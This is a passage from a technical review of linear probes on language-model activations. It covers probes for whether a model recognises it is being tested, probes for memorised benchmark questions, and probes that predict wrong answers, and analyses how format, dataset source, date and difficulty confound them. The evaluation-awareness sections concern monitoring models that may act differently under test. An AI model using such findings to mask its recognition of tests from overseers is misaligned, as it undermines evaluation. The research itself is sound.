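where $x_c$ is $+1$ for a test and $-1$ for ordinary use, $x_f$ is $+1$ for benchmark format and $-1$ for free-form, and $m$ is the midpoint. A probe that takes the difference between the two class averages on the diagonal gets the direction $w = c + f$. An ordinary request in benchmark format has $x_c = -1$ and $x_f = +1$, so its score is

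$$(h - m)^\top w = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - c)^\top (c + f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert f \rVert^2 - \lVert c \rVert^2\right).$$

The probe classifies it as a test whenever format shifts the activations further than context does, even if the shift from context is large. The standard probe's failure therefore suggests that format is the stronger feature, but it doesn't show that the activations lack information about context. (Devbunova used logistic regression, which needn't choose exactly this direction.)

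When the four cells are equal in size, the format shifts cancel and the direction becomes $w = c$. The score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_c \lVert c \rVert^2 + x_f\, c^\top f)$. If $c$ and $f$ overlap, format still affects the score, but it can't reverse the classification unless $|c^\top f| > \lVert c \rVert^2$.

### Dataset source as a second proxy

The paired probe's success could also be explained by differences between the source datasets. All the ordinary prompts in Devbunova's table, including the rewritten ones, come from ShareGPT, and all the test prompts come from other datasets. Source therefore still tracks the label, even though format now varies independently of it. In the model above, source adds a vector $s$ that always has the same sign as $c$, so the four-cell direction is $c + s$. The probe could classify every prompt correctly even if $c$ were zero.

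This is an inference from the design, not a finding of Devbunova's, but several details make it plausible. The MuTual cell contains only the opening turn of each dialogue, without the question that made it a test item, and Devbunova describes it as an approximation. A reader would probably struggle to tell from an opening line that a test is under way. Yet the paired probe classified 100% of these turns as evaluation, which is easier to explain if it detects MuTual itself. The MuTual turns are also shorter than the other prompts. For the non-evaluation prompts, a probe could learn the topics that ShareGPT users ask about, or the style of the multiple-choice questions DeepSeek-V3 wrote.

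The held-out test doesn't rule this out. Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the remaining 20%, so both parts contain prompts from the same sources. If the split was random, a ShareGPT message could be in the training part and its rewritten version in the test part.

In the same paper, Devbunova came close to testing the probes on new sources by applying both to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. These are evaluation prompts by the rule that put MuTual in the test column, but the paired probe classified none of them as evaluation. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. It is also evidence that the probe did not learn a general concept of being tested, though not decisive evidence, since a harmful request may look to the model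 like a real one from a malicious user.

A proper test would train the probe on all four combinations of label and format, then evaluate it on new datasets for each combination. A fall to chance would show that the probe had learned to recognise particular datasets, an explanation we could rule out if it stayed accurate in every combination. Holding out a format would instead test whether the probe relies on other differences in format. The training data balanced benchmark layout against free-form text, but a probe that ignores this difference might still be misled by programming tasks, for example, if they appeared only as tests.

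*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes two checks for this kind of confound. Its probes were supposed to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using problems from three datasets. The first check trains an identical probe to predict the dataset. If it is as accurate as the original, the original may be detecting the dataset. The second check subtracts from each activation whatever a linear model can predict from the problem's format, then probes what is left. Under the paper's rule, if accuracy falls to about chance, the original separation came entirely from format. This rule is too strong when format and label are closely correlated, because the subtraction then removes the target along with the proxy. Only data in which format and label vary separately can show which one the probe detects.

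### Format as a clue to being tested

Calling the standard probe's 94.5% an error is also problematic, because whether a prompt belongs to a test depends on the sender, and the model has only the text. A question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test. If the model internally classifies such questions as tests, a probe that read this classification perfectly would also label the rewritten requests as tests.

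Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, provide some evidence about that judgement. They asked open models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment, and ran 32 models on Devbunova's crossed dataset, where the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491 on that dataset and 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. They report that it relied on format, scoring above 0.9 on test questions in benchmark format and near zero on ordinary requests in the same format. So its own answers about these requests mostly matched the standard probe's. The comparison is rough, because the model also labelled 67% of the real conversations in the transcript dataset as evaluations. Models may also differ in what they rely on. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to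 Context with Model Scale*, found that the smallest models mostly cite format in their stated reasoning, while larger ones cite context more often.

The crossed design can't distinguish a probe that detects lettered options from one that detects the model's belief, based on those options, that it is being tested. One could separate the two by keeping the layout fixed and changing other evidence of a test, for instance by having a teacher explain that she is drafting a quiz and wants the answer key. A probe for layout should give the same score with and without the explanation.

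Nayan and colleagues argue that models also represent the distinction internally in a way that doesn't depend on format. They trained a logistic regression probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for prompts from the dataset Nguyen and colleagues used, then tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. The alterations reduced the model's own accuracy from 0.575 to as little as 0.338, but the probe's AUROC never fell below 0.98.

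The three alterations are the weak point because each adds the same words to every prompt, whatever its label. One appends a request to answer in a fixed data format, and the other two begin the prompt with a passage telling the model that it is being tested. The probe can therefore still use any difference in layout between the test prompts and the ordinary ones. The result shows that the probe tolerates extra text, but Devbunova's rewriting would be a much harder test.

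### Probes from matched prompt pairs

Another way to keep format out of the training data is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 such pairs from earlier work. One prompt in a pair might contain "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", followed by the same task. The direction is again the average difference at the last token.

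Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 100 real chats from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. They acknowledge that the two test datasets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on such features because the training pairs hold style and content fixed.

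The pairs remove benchmark layout from training but introduce another proxy. Words such as "evaluator" now match the label perfectly, so the direction may represent the topic of evaluation, or whether the other party is a user or an AI, rather than a conclusion that the model is being tested. The transfer to MASK is evidence against the direction detecting only the exact training phrases, since few of them would appear there, but it doesn't rule out these broader explanations. Matching the training pairs also doesn't control for differences between the test sets. A direction can separate MASK from WildChat because it correlates with role-play instructions or length, and comparing it with random directions won't reveal that. A text-only baseline on the same 200 prompts would be more informative.

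One of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, showed signs of such a correlation. Its last-token probe worked only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, the middle layers separated the datasets with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means that MASK prompts tended to score as less test-like than real chats. A threshold they had set on two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, was in the wrong direction for MASK. They describe the separation as real but with a sign that depends on the benchmark, whereas a direction that represented being tested should keep the same sign across benchmarks.

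They also compared the probe's scores with GPT-5.4's ratings, from 0 to 3, of how much each model's output showed awareness of being evaluated. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models it was no stronger than with random directions. This is weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated 0, which leaves little variation to correlate with. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the average rating by at most 0.2 points in one model and 1.5 in another. The direction can therefore affect the output, but a direction for the topic of evaluation would also lead a model to write about evaluators.

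Testing for the wording problem takes fairly little work. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests whether a probe that reads which instruction a prompt contained merely distinguishes two fixed strings. It uses many wordings of each instruction and holds out each wording once. At layers 24 and 32, the AUROC was at least 0.974 on wordings the probe had never seen, while at earlier layers the probe depended on the particular wording. The same procedure would suit the 16 pairs, with "examiner", "benchmark" and indirect hints each held out in turn.

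Probes trained on contrasting prompts have done worse on Devbunova's crossed data. Nayan and colleagues used Nguyen and colleagues' method to train probes on ten Gemma models, and each model's best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75. Each was chosen from at least 25 layers, and the averages over all layers ran from 0.46 to 0.60, so part of the advantage over chance may come from choosing the layer after seeing the scores. The source of each prompt also still correlates with its label in this dataset.

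*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) avoids dataset labels by testing whether ten probes can predict if a model will produce a particular marker in its output. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Four directions from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four were below chance on WildChat. One of them scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, which would have looked like strong evidence without the other tests.

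## Memorised test questions beyond differences in wording

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, most of which are public sets of questions. If those questions were in a model's training data, the model may score well by recalling them, which researchers call contamination. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly, because most developers don't publish their training data, so some researchers look for traces in the model instead. Membership inference is the general task of working out whether a text was in the training data. Texts that were in it are called members, and all others are called non-members.

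The target here is membership, or whether a text was in the model's training data. The proxies are the other ways members and non-members differ, usually date, topic and style. These differences are hard to avoid because researchers who don't know what a model trained on tend to pick old texts as members and texts published after training as non-members. A probe that separates the two groups may therefore only be separating old texts from new ones.

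### The blind baseline

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark for membership inference. Its members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages from after the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested how well members can be separated from non-members without querying any model.

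The first method was a crude rule that finds the dates in a passage and labels the passage a member if the latest date is before 2023. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the rule caught 52.3% of members. The best published method, which had access to a model unlike the rule, caught 43.2%. A classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%.

A classifier like this, which uses the text but not the model under study, is a blind baseline. Das and colleagues found one that beat the best reported result on each of eight datasets, though by less than one percentage point on three of them.

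Some of these datasets were carefully designed to remove the differences. One research group took books published between 1850 and 1910 for both sets, using those added to Project Gutenberg, an online library, before February 2019 as members and later additions as non-members. But the library had changed the text it puts at the front of each book, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". A blind baseline that used such details caught 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, against 18.8% for the published method. It still caught 16.6% using only the text of the books. The same group later compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term tied to a conference deadline that month.

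Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about whether models reveal their training data. They are right about the evaluations, but the published methods may still detect memorisation. The word-count classifier learns from labelled examples in the same dataset, while many of the published methods compute a fixed score from the model's output without training on the labels. A signal can also score below a baseline and still add information to it, as with part of speech.

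As a remedy, they recommend using models whose developers randomly split the data into training and held-out parts. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) drew members and non-members from the same distribution for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Every published method fell to an AUROC of about 0.51.

### A probe for membership

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, used a model's activations to detect whether a text was in its training data. To get labelled examples for a probe, they collected texts the model hadn't seen, labelled a random half as members, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on that half. They then trained a linear probe on the copy's last-token activations to distinguish the two halves, and applied it to the original model.

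On WikiMIA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 for Pythia-2.8B, an open model, compared with 0.655 for the best method based on the model's output. The blind baseline does much better. Any detector that catches 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate has an AUROC of at least about 0.90. (The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues used passages of at most 32 tokens, which may be harder to date.)

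Liu and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, so the probe can't have learned to detect dates from them. The confound comes from the test data, as it does for the evaluation-awareness probe of Nguyen and colleagues. A passage about 2023 mentions people and events that are absent from an older model's training data. A direction that tracks how familiar the subject is would therefore separate WikiMIA's two sets even if the model had been trained on none of the articles. Liu and colleagues also chose the layer by its score on part of the same benchmark, which favours layers that pick up the difference in date.

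A further test used a model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with benchmark questions. Members and non-members came from the same benchmark, so date no longer separated them. The probe scored 0.540 on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions that had appeared once in the training data, and 0.519 on CommonsenseQA, which had appeared twice. It still did better than the six methods based on output, which scored between 0.461 and 0.530.

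We would expect the drop from 0.698 if most of the WikiMIA score came from date. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of copies, which could also be right, since a Wikipedia article's text may occur many times in a training set. The two tests also used different models. Separating these explanations would require varying the number of copies while keeping the model and the dates fixed.

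### Braun's protocol

In *Excess Separability*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, Braun proposes a stricter way to probe for contamination. It compares suspect items, which may have been in the training data, with reference items, which probably were not. Braun tested the statistical steps on activations simulated to reflect a difference in wording between the two sets but no memorisation, and counted how often each version of the test wrongly reported contamination. The target false-positive rate was 5%.

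The first step is to choose reference items, which should be exchangeable with the suspect items, meaning that someone who sees only an item's text can't guess better than chance which set it came from. The surest way is to split a pool of questions at random before training and train on only one half. A weaker option is to commission new questions that match the old ones, as another group did for the maths benchmark GSM8K. One can also use the held-out part of a training corpus. Braun checks the reference set with a blind baseline and gives no verdict if the baseline can tell the two sets apart, because no later step can repair a bad reference set.

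Next, Braun reads the activations at the end of the question, before the answer appears. Contamination raises scores, so membership correlates with whether the model answers correctly. Activations computed over the answer partly reflect how plausible that answer is to the model, and a probe could use this. If the suspect questions were merely easier, such a probe would falsely indicate contamination in a clean model. If they were equally difficult, it could still succeed by detecting the raised scores that contamination is meant to explain. Braun gives no simulated error rate for this step. It offers only partial protection, because the trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted correctness from activations recorded before the answer.

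The obvious statistic is the probe's accuracy minus that of the blind baseline. In the simulations, its false-positive rate depended on how many features the baseline used. With 96 features it was 3%, and with 400 it was 53%. A larger set of features is harder to fit from the same number of items, so the baseline became less accurate and the probe seemed to have a bigger advantage. Braun instead compares the probe's accuracy $A_\ell$ across layers $\ell$, using a contrast

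$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell, \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0,$$

with weights that rise with depth. Subtracting the same baseline accuracy from every layer leaves $T$ unchanged, because the weights sum to zero, so the size of the baseline no longer matters. $T$ measures whether the two sets become easier to separate deeper in the network. The price is that it can't detect a trace that is equally strong at every layer.

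The contrast works only if differences in wording are equally easy to read at every depth. When Braun made them easier to read in later layers, the contrast mistook this for memorisation. When they faded with depth, it missed real memorisation. Braun therefore measures how readable wording is at each layer, using a placebo comparison. This splits the reference items into two groups that differ in some feature of the text. The model has seen neither group, so whatever separates them can't be memorisation. Among the possible splits, Braun picks the one that is about as easy to separate at the embedding layer, before the network has mixed in any context, as the suspect and reference items are. The corrected statistic is

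$$T_{\text{adj}} = \sum_\ell w_\ell \left(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right).$$

The placebo comparison needs as many items as the real one, because a probe's accuracy depends on the size of its training set. The reference set must therefore be twice as large as the suspect set.

Finally, one needs to know how large $T_{\text{adj}}$ could be by chance. Braun shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference" among the items, refits the probe and recomputes the statistic, many times over. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

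$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with a value at least as large as the real one}\}}{1 + B}.$$

Hewitt and Liang's control task also used random labels, but to measure how much a probe can memorise. A common alternative is to resample the items but keep the fitted probe, even though different items would have produced a different probe. Refitting is fast here because Braun uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. With 1,000 items per set, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, while refitting from scratch would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

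These are the simulated false-positive rates for each simpler choice and its replacement:

| Simpler choice | False positives | Replacement | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a blind baseline with 1,200 features | 98.8% | Contrast across layers | 2.5% |
| Assume wording is equally readable at all depths | 71.7% | Subtract the placebo profile | 5.0% |
| Placebo with half as many items | 21.7% | Placebo of equal size | 6.7% |
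| Resample items, keep the probe | up to 8.7% | Shuffle labels, refit the probe | 2.0–2.5% |

The second row is for a simulation in which wording became 50% easier to separate with depth. Braun reports using only 40 to 60 simulated audits per setting, so the smaller rates are imprecise, but the large failures are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### Uncertainty in the correction

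Braun then ran the protocol on real models. For two small Pythia models on WikiMIA, the blind baseline was about 86% accurate, so the items weren't exchangeable and Braun gave no verdict. In four audits, Braun compared the training and held-out parts of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. The blind baseline was close to chance in these audits, and the protocol found no contamination.

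The most informative test used Oren and colleagues' contaminated models again. They had inserted a random subset of the questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, and the questions they left out make an ideal reference set. The blind baseline was 50.8–51.5% accurate. Braun ran four audits:

| Copies in training data | Text shown to the model | p-value, correction treated as exact | Spread of correction ÷ spread of null | p-value, correction treated as uncertain |
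|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |

Braun found several reasons to doubt that one of the original p-values, 0.0075, reflects a real detection. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven. With seven copies, the corrected statistic had the opposite sign when the model saw only the question. Without the placebo correction, the result wasn't significant.

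The permutation test treated the placebo profile as exact, although it was estimated from only one of many possible splits. When Braun re-estimated the profile with eight random seeds, the resulting correction had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution (the statistic's values across shuffles), which was supposed to describe chance.

Braun solved this by adding random noise with the correction's variance to the null distribution. We can roughly check the effect by hand. If the two sources of error are independent and normal, their variances add, so the null distribution becomes $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times as wide. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.48, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. Braun's figure is 0.0745. The apparent detection depended on treating an estimate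 as exact, so the protocol returns no verdict.

This problem had not appeared in the simulations because they split the reference items by the same variable that made the two sets differ. With real text, a researcher has to guess which feature to split by, and a poor guess makes the split almost arbitrary. When Braun simulated poor guesses, the correction became about twenty times as variable.

The correction may have been unnecessary for the PIQA audits. Oren and colleagues chose the inserted questions at random, so any difference in wording between the two sets is due to chance, which the permutation test already allows for. A test of the probe's plain accuracy would also have been valid, and could have detected a trace that doesn't change with depth. Subtracting the placebo profile added noise without removing any bias. The correction is more useful when the reference items match only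 approximately, as commissioned questions do, but the noise it adds still matters there.

### When a null result means something

A probe may find nothing because the model has no trace of the questions or because the test was too weak to detect one. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse the same ambiguity for probes of demographic information, such as gender, in a model's activations. Their probes had an AUROC of about 1 when every sentence mentioned the attribute. In their main example, the AUROC fell to 0.70 when about 30% of sentences mentioned it, and to 0.55 in a sample of a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions. The model was the same each time, so the 0.55 is not evidence that it lacks the information. Hai and Li recommend calling such an audit "underpowered" rather than calling the model "unbiased".

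The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative held-out cases has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}.$$

For a test with a 5% false-positive rate to have 80% power, the true AUROC must exceed 0.5 by about $2.49\,\sigma_0$.

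For the contaminated model, Liu and colleagues tested on about 800 members and 800 non-members per benchmark, which gives $\sigma_0 \approx 0.014$. A test of that size can reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.536 or more. The AUROC of 0.540 on PubMedQA is 2.8 standard deviations above chance, so it probably reflects a real but small difference between the sets. The 0.519 on CommonsenseQA is only 1.3 standard deviations above chance and could easily be luck. Reliably detecting a true AUROC of 0.52 would take about 2,600 items of each kind.

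The formula assumes that the probe was fixed before it was applied to the test items. Hai and Li found that cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the same sample in turn, made the standard deviation 20–31% larger. Treating five repeated splits of one sample as five independent experiments gave false-positive rates of 22–37% instead of 5%.

A low AUROC also doesn't rule out strong memorisation of a few items. Hai and Li analyse signals that only some of the texts carry, and their idea is easy to adapt to contamination. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the members leave an unmistakable trace and the rest leave none. The AUROC is then $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2$, which is 0.54 when $\alpha$ is 8%, so a model could have memorised about one question in twelve perfectly while the AUROC stayed close to chance. The share of members detected at a very low false-positive rate would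 reveal this. Das and colleagues report that share for several datasets.

Traces are also likely to be weak in models with large training sets. Gomez found that the average difference between members and non-members in CLIP shrinks in proportion to the size of the training set, for a fixed number of passes through the data. For small effects, a test needs four times as many items when the AUROC's excess over 0.5 is halved.

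In Braun's simulations, the protocol had about 80% power when memorisation raised the probe's accuracy by one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer. Detecting memorisation is harder in real text. A poor choice of splitting feature cut the power from 0.825 to 0.450 in one simulation, and widening the null distribution reduces it further. No one knows how many copies of a question it takes to raise accuracy by one percentage point, so the null results on PIQA don't show that fifty copies leave no trace. Braun proposes to find out by training small models on questions repeated 0 to 32 times, which would give the smallest number of copies the test can reliably detect.

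## Correct answers beyond output confidence and question difficulty

A probe that predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong may succeed because it tracks the model's output confidence or the question's difficulty. The model multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed matrix and turns the result into a probability for every possible next token in its vocabulary, so a probe on the late layers can pick up much of the information in those probabilities. Answers with low probability are wrong more often, so a probe could predict errors just by restating the token probabilities.

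The other proxy is the difficulty of the question. Like the hypothetical probe that detects only fame, a probe that detects only difficulty can score well on a mix of easy and hard questions, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

### A stacked baseline

Li and colleagues built a baseline from almost everything observable about an answer without reading the activations. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier from a public catalogue. An answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but incorrect identifier doesn't count as an error. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four options.

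They divided the observable information into five blocks. These are the AUROCs of each block alone for Qwen:

| Block | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| The identifiers or letter given | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Surface form, such as length and format | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| Text of the answer or chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| Generation signals | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Text of the prompt | 0.646 | 0.578 |
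| All five combined | 0.989 | 0.820 |

The generation signals include token probabilities, entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens) and agreement among repeated samples.

Combining the blocks by joining them into one long list, as in conditional probing, can drown out a block that is much smaller than another. When Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features, the simple features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe was effectively a probe on the hidden states alone.

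Li and colleagues used two-level stacking instead. At the first level, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each block, which reduces the block to one score. At the second, another logistic regression combined the five scores. They trained the second level on scores for answers that the first level hadn't seen, because a block that overfits its training data would otherwise look more reliable than it is. To add the hidden states, they fitted a sixth first-level classifier and gave its score to the second level along with the other five. With $S^*$ for the stacked baseline and $H$ for the hidden states, the gain is

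$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*).$$

Stacking can also make a baseline worse than its best block, and some of the gain from adding hidden states would then only make up that loss. To guard against this, Li and colleagues ran a non-inferiority check, which required 95% confidence that the baseline was no more than 0.02 below any single block. Both models passed on both tasks, but a margin of 0.02 is lenient for gains this small. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline scored 0.006 below the generation signals alone, so about a fifth of the 0.0289 gain from adding hidden states only makes up that loss.

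These are the gains, with each one also expressed as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score:

| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Both | Gain | Share of distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
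| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7916 | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

On multiple choice, the hidden states alone scored higher than the full baseline, by 0.0094 for Qwen (0.8292 against 0.8198) and by 0.0451 for Llama. On recall, they scored well below it.

The last row adds the full response to the baseline because the two models answer differently. Qwen usually gives only a letter, while Llama writes an explanation, with a median length of 886 characters, that the original baseline left out. This addition improved Llama's baseline and cut the gain by a third. For Qwen, the gain fell only from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

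The paper's abstract reports gains of about 0.004 and 0.039 for the two tasks without naming a model. These figures match the Llama results, which were 0.0040 on recall and 0.0387 on multiple choice with the full response in the baseline. Li and colleagues classify the Llama analyses as non-confirmatory. The Qwen analysis, which they fixed before looking at the labels, gave gains of 0.0016 on recall and 0.0289 on multiple choice.

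### Ceiling effects

The hidden states predict errors better on recall than on multiple choice, but they add far less to the baseline on recall. This is because the recall label, whether an identifier exists, depends only on the identifier, so a classifier that sees the identifier can score 0.983 by learning which ones are real. Qwen's full baseline reaches 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could improve on it by only 0.0111.

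This is a ceiling effect, where a score near its maximum has little room to improve. As a share of the available room, most of the gains are similar, at 14–17%. These shares are rough because the true room for improvement is unknown, but they give no reason to think that the hidden states carry much less information on recall.

A further test supports this reading. Li and colleagues tested each classifier on identifiers from a group it hadn't trained on. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, or 15% of the possible improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because they had to redefine the labels and hidden states for each group, and this baseline narrowly failed the non-inferiority check.

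A better probe is also limited by the ceiling. When Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a standalone statement that it exists and probed those statements, the hidden states' AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but their gain over the known proxies reached only 0.0043. Some of the rise in AUROC may be memorisation, since about 94% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data.

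### Comparing answers to the same question

Li and colleagues' baseline controls only weakly for difficulty. In multiple choice, the prompt block scored 0.578, so it captured little of what makes a question hard for Qwen. Agreement among samples captures some of this indirectly. Each question also contributed only one answer, so the analysis can't compare different answers to the same question.

Kirin's experiments show how much difficulty can matter. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a "looped" model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. On the first set of logic puzzles, described earlier, hidden states from the first 48 tokens added 0.243 to the AUROC of token log-probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline: the length of the prompt, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and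 which option is correct. (The last is a fair control, because the hidden states contain it, but a real monitoring system wouldn't know it.)

| Baseline on the second set | Baseline alone | With hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| Log-probabilities and puzzle features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 |

The puzzle features removed about two-thirds of the gain, though Kirin also changed how the combined probe worked between the two rows. The remaining gain is 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval includes zero depends on the arbitrary order in which the computer breaks ties when dividing the questions into folds. Across 31 tie-breaking orders, the gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in only 16.

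A within-question comparison controls for difficulty without measuring it. Write a probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$ as

$$s(q,a) = g(q) + r(q,a),$$

where $g(q)$ is the part that depends only on the question. For a right answer $a^+$ and a wrong answer $a^-$ to the same question, the difference is

$$s(q,a^+) - s(q,a^-) = r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-).$$

The within-question AUROC pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty, topic and everything else about the question are the same for both. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. For Kirin's probe it was the 74% reported earlier, compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and puzzle features.

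However, comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove proxies that differ between those answers. In 78% of Kirin's 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may have detected reasoning that was about to end too early. This needn't require activations, since a classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly. The probe scored 53% on grade-school mathematics and 57% on a sibling model, neither clearly different from chance.

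Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found an even larger role for difficulty in programming. They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem, and used tests to determine which programs were correct. They trained probes at three points and scored them both on all programs pooled together and within problems:

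| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When the model judges the program | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that had seen only the problem did as well as one that had seen the program, so the pooled score of 0.891 reflects which problems the model can solve. For gpt-oss, the activations did distinguish good programs from bad ones within a problem, but the within-problem score fell from 0.772 to 0.609 when Campos and colleagues trained the judging probe on one programming language and tested it on another.

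The same change of language erased most of the probes' advantage over output confidence, measured here as the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's pooled score fell from 0.878 to 0.790, while confidence stayed at about 0.76. For gpt-oss, the probe's score fell from 0.859 to 0.693, about the same as the 0.691 for confidence. These scores compare the probes and confidence as separate detectors, so the probes might still add information when combined with confidence.

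Campos and colleagues had more success with a different target, whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. They searched for six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict. To do this, they copied part of the state from one run into another and checked whether the verdict changed to match. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to these directions scored 0.728 after a change of language, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.48–0.61 for random sets of six directions. The improvement came mainly from recognising problems on which the model judges badly, and it didn't appear in gpt-oss.

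### Noisy measures of difficulty

When researchers can't compare answers to the same question, they have to measure difficulty and include it in the baseline. Any measure will be imperfect, and this alone can make internal features improve on the baseline.

Suppose a question's true difficulty $D$ has variance 1. The researcher's proxy is $P = D + \varepsilon_1$ and the probe's score is $F = D + \varepsilon_2$, where the two noise terms are independent of each other and of $D$, and each has variance 1. The proxy alone explains

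$$\frac{1}{1+1} = 50\%$$

of the variance in $D$. Averaging $P$ and $F$ halves the variance of the noise, so together they explain

$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 67\%.$$

The probe's score contains only difficulty and noise, yet adding it improves the estimate of difficulty by 17 percentage points. If difficulty affects whether the model answers correctly, the better estimate will also predict correctness better. A researcher who found this conditional gain might wrongly conclude that the hidden states contain something beyond difficulty. The score does improve prediction, but only relative to this particular measure of difficulty.

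A better proxy reduces the false gain, but only a perfect proxy eliminates it. If the variance of the proxy's noise is 0.25 instead of 1, the proxy alone explains 80% of the variance in difficulty, and adding the same probe raises this to 83%.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. The two correlate at 0.49 because both rise with the temperature. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it feels, when temperature accounts for only 40% of the variance in those ratings, leaves a correlation of 0.33. They found a false association in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

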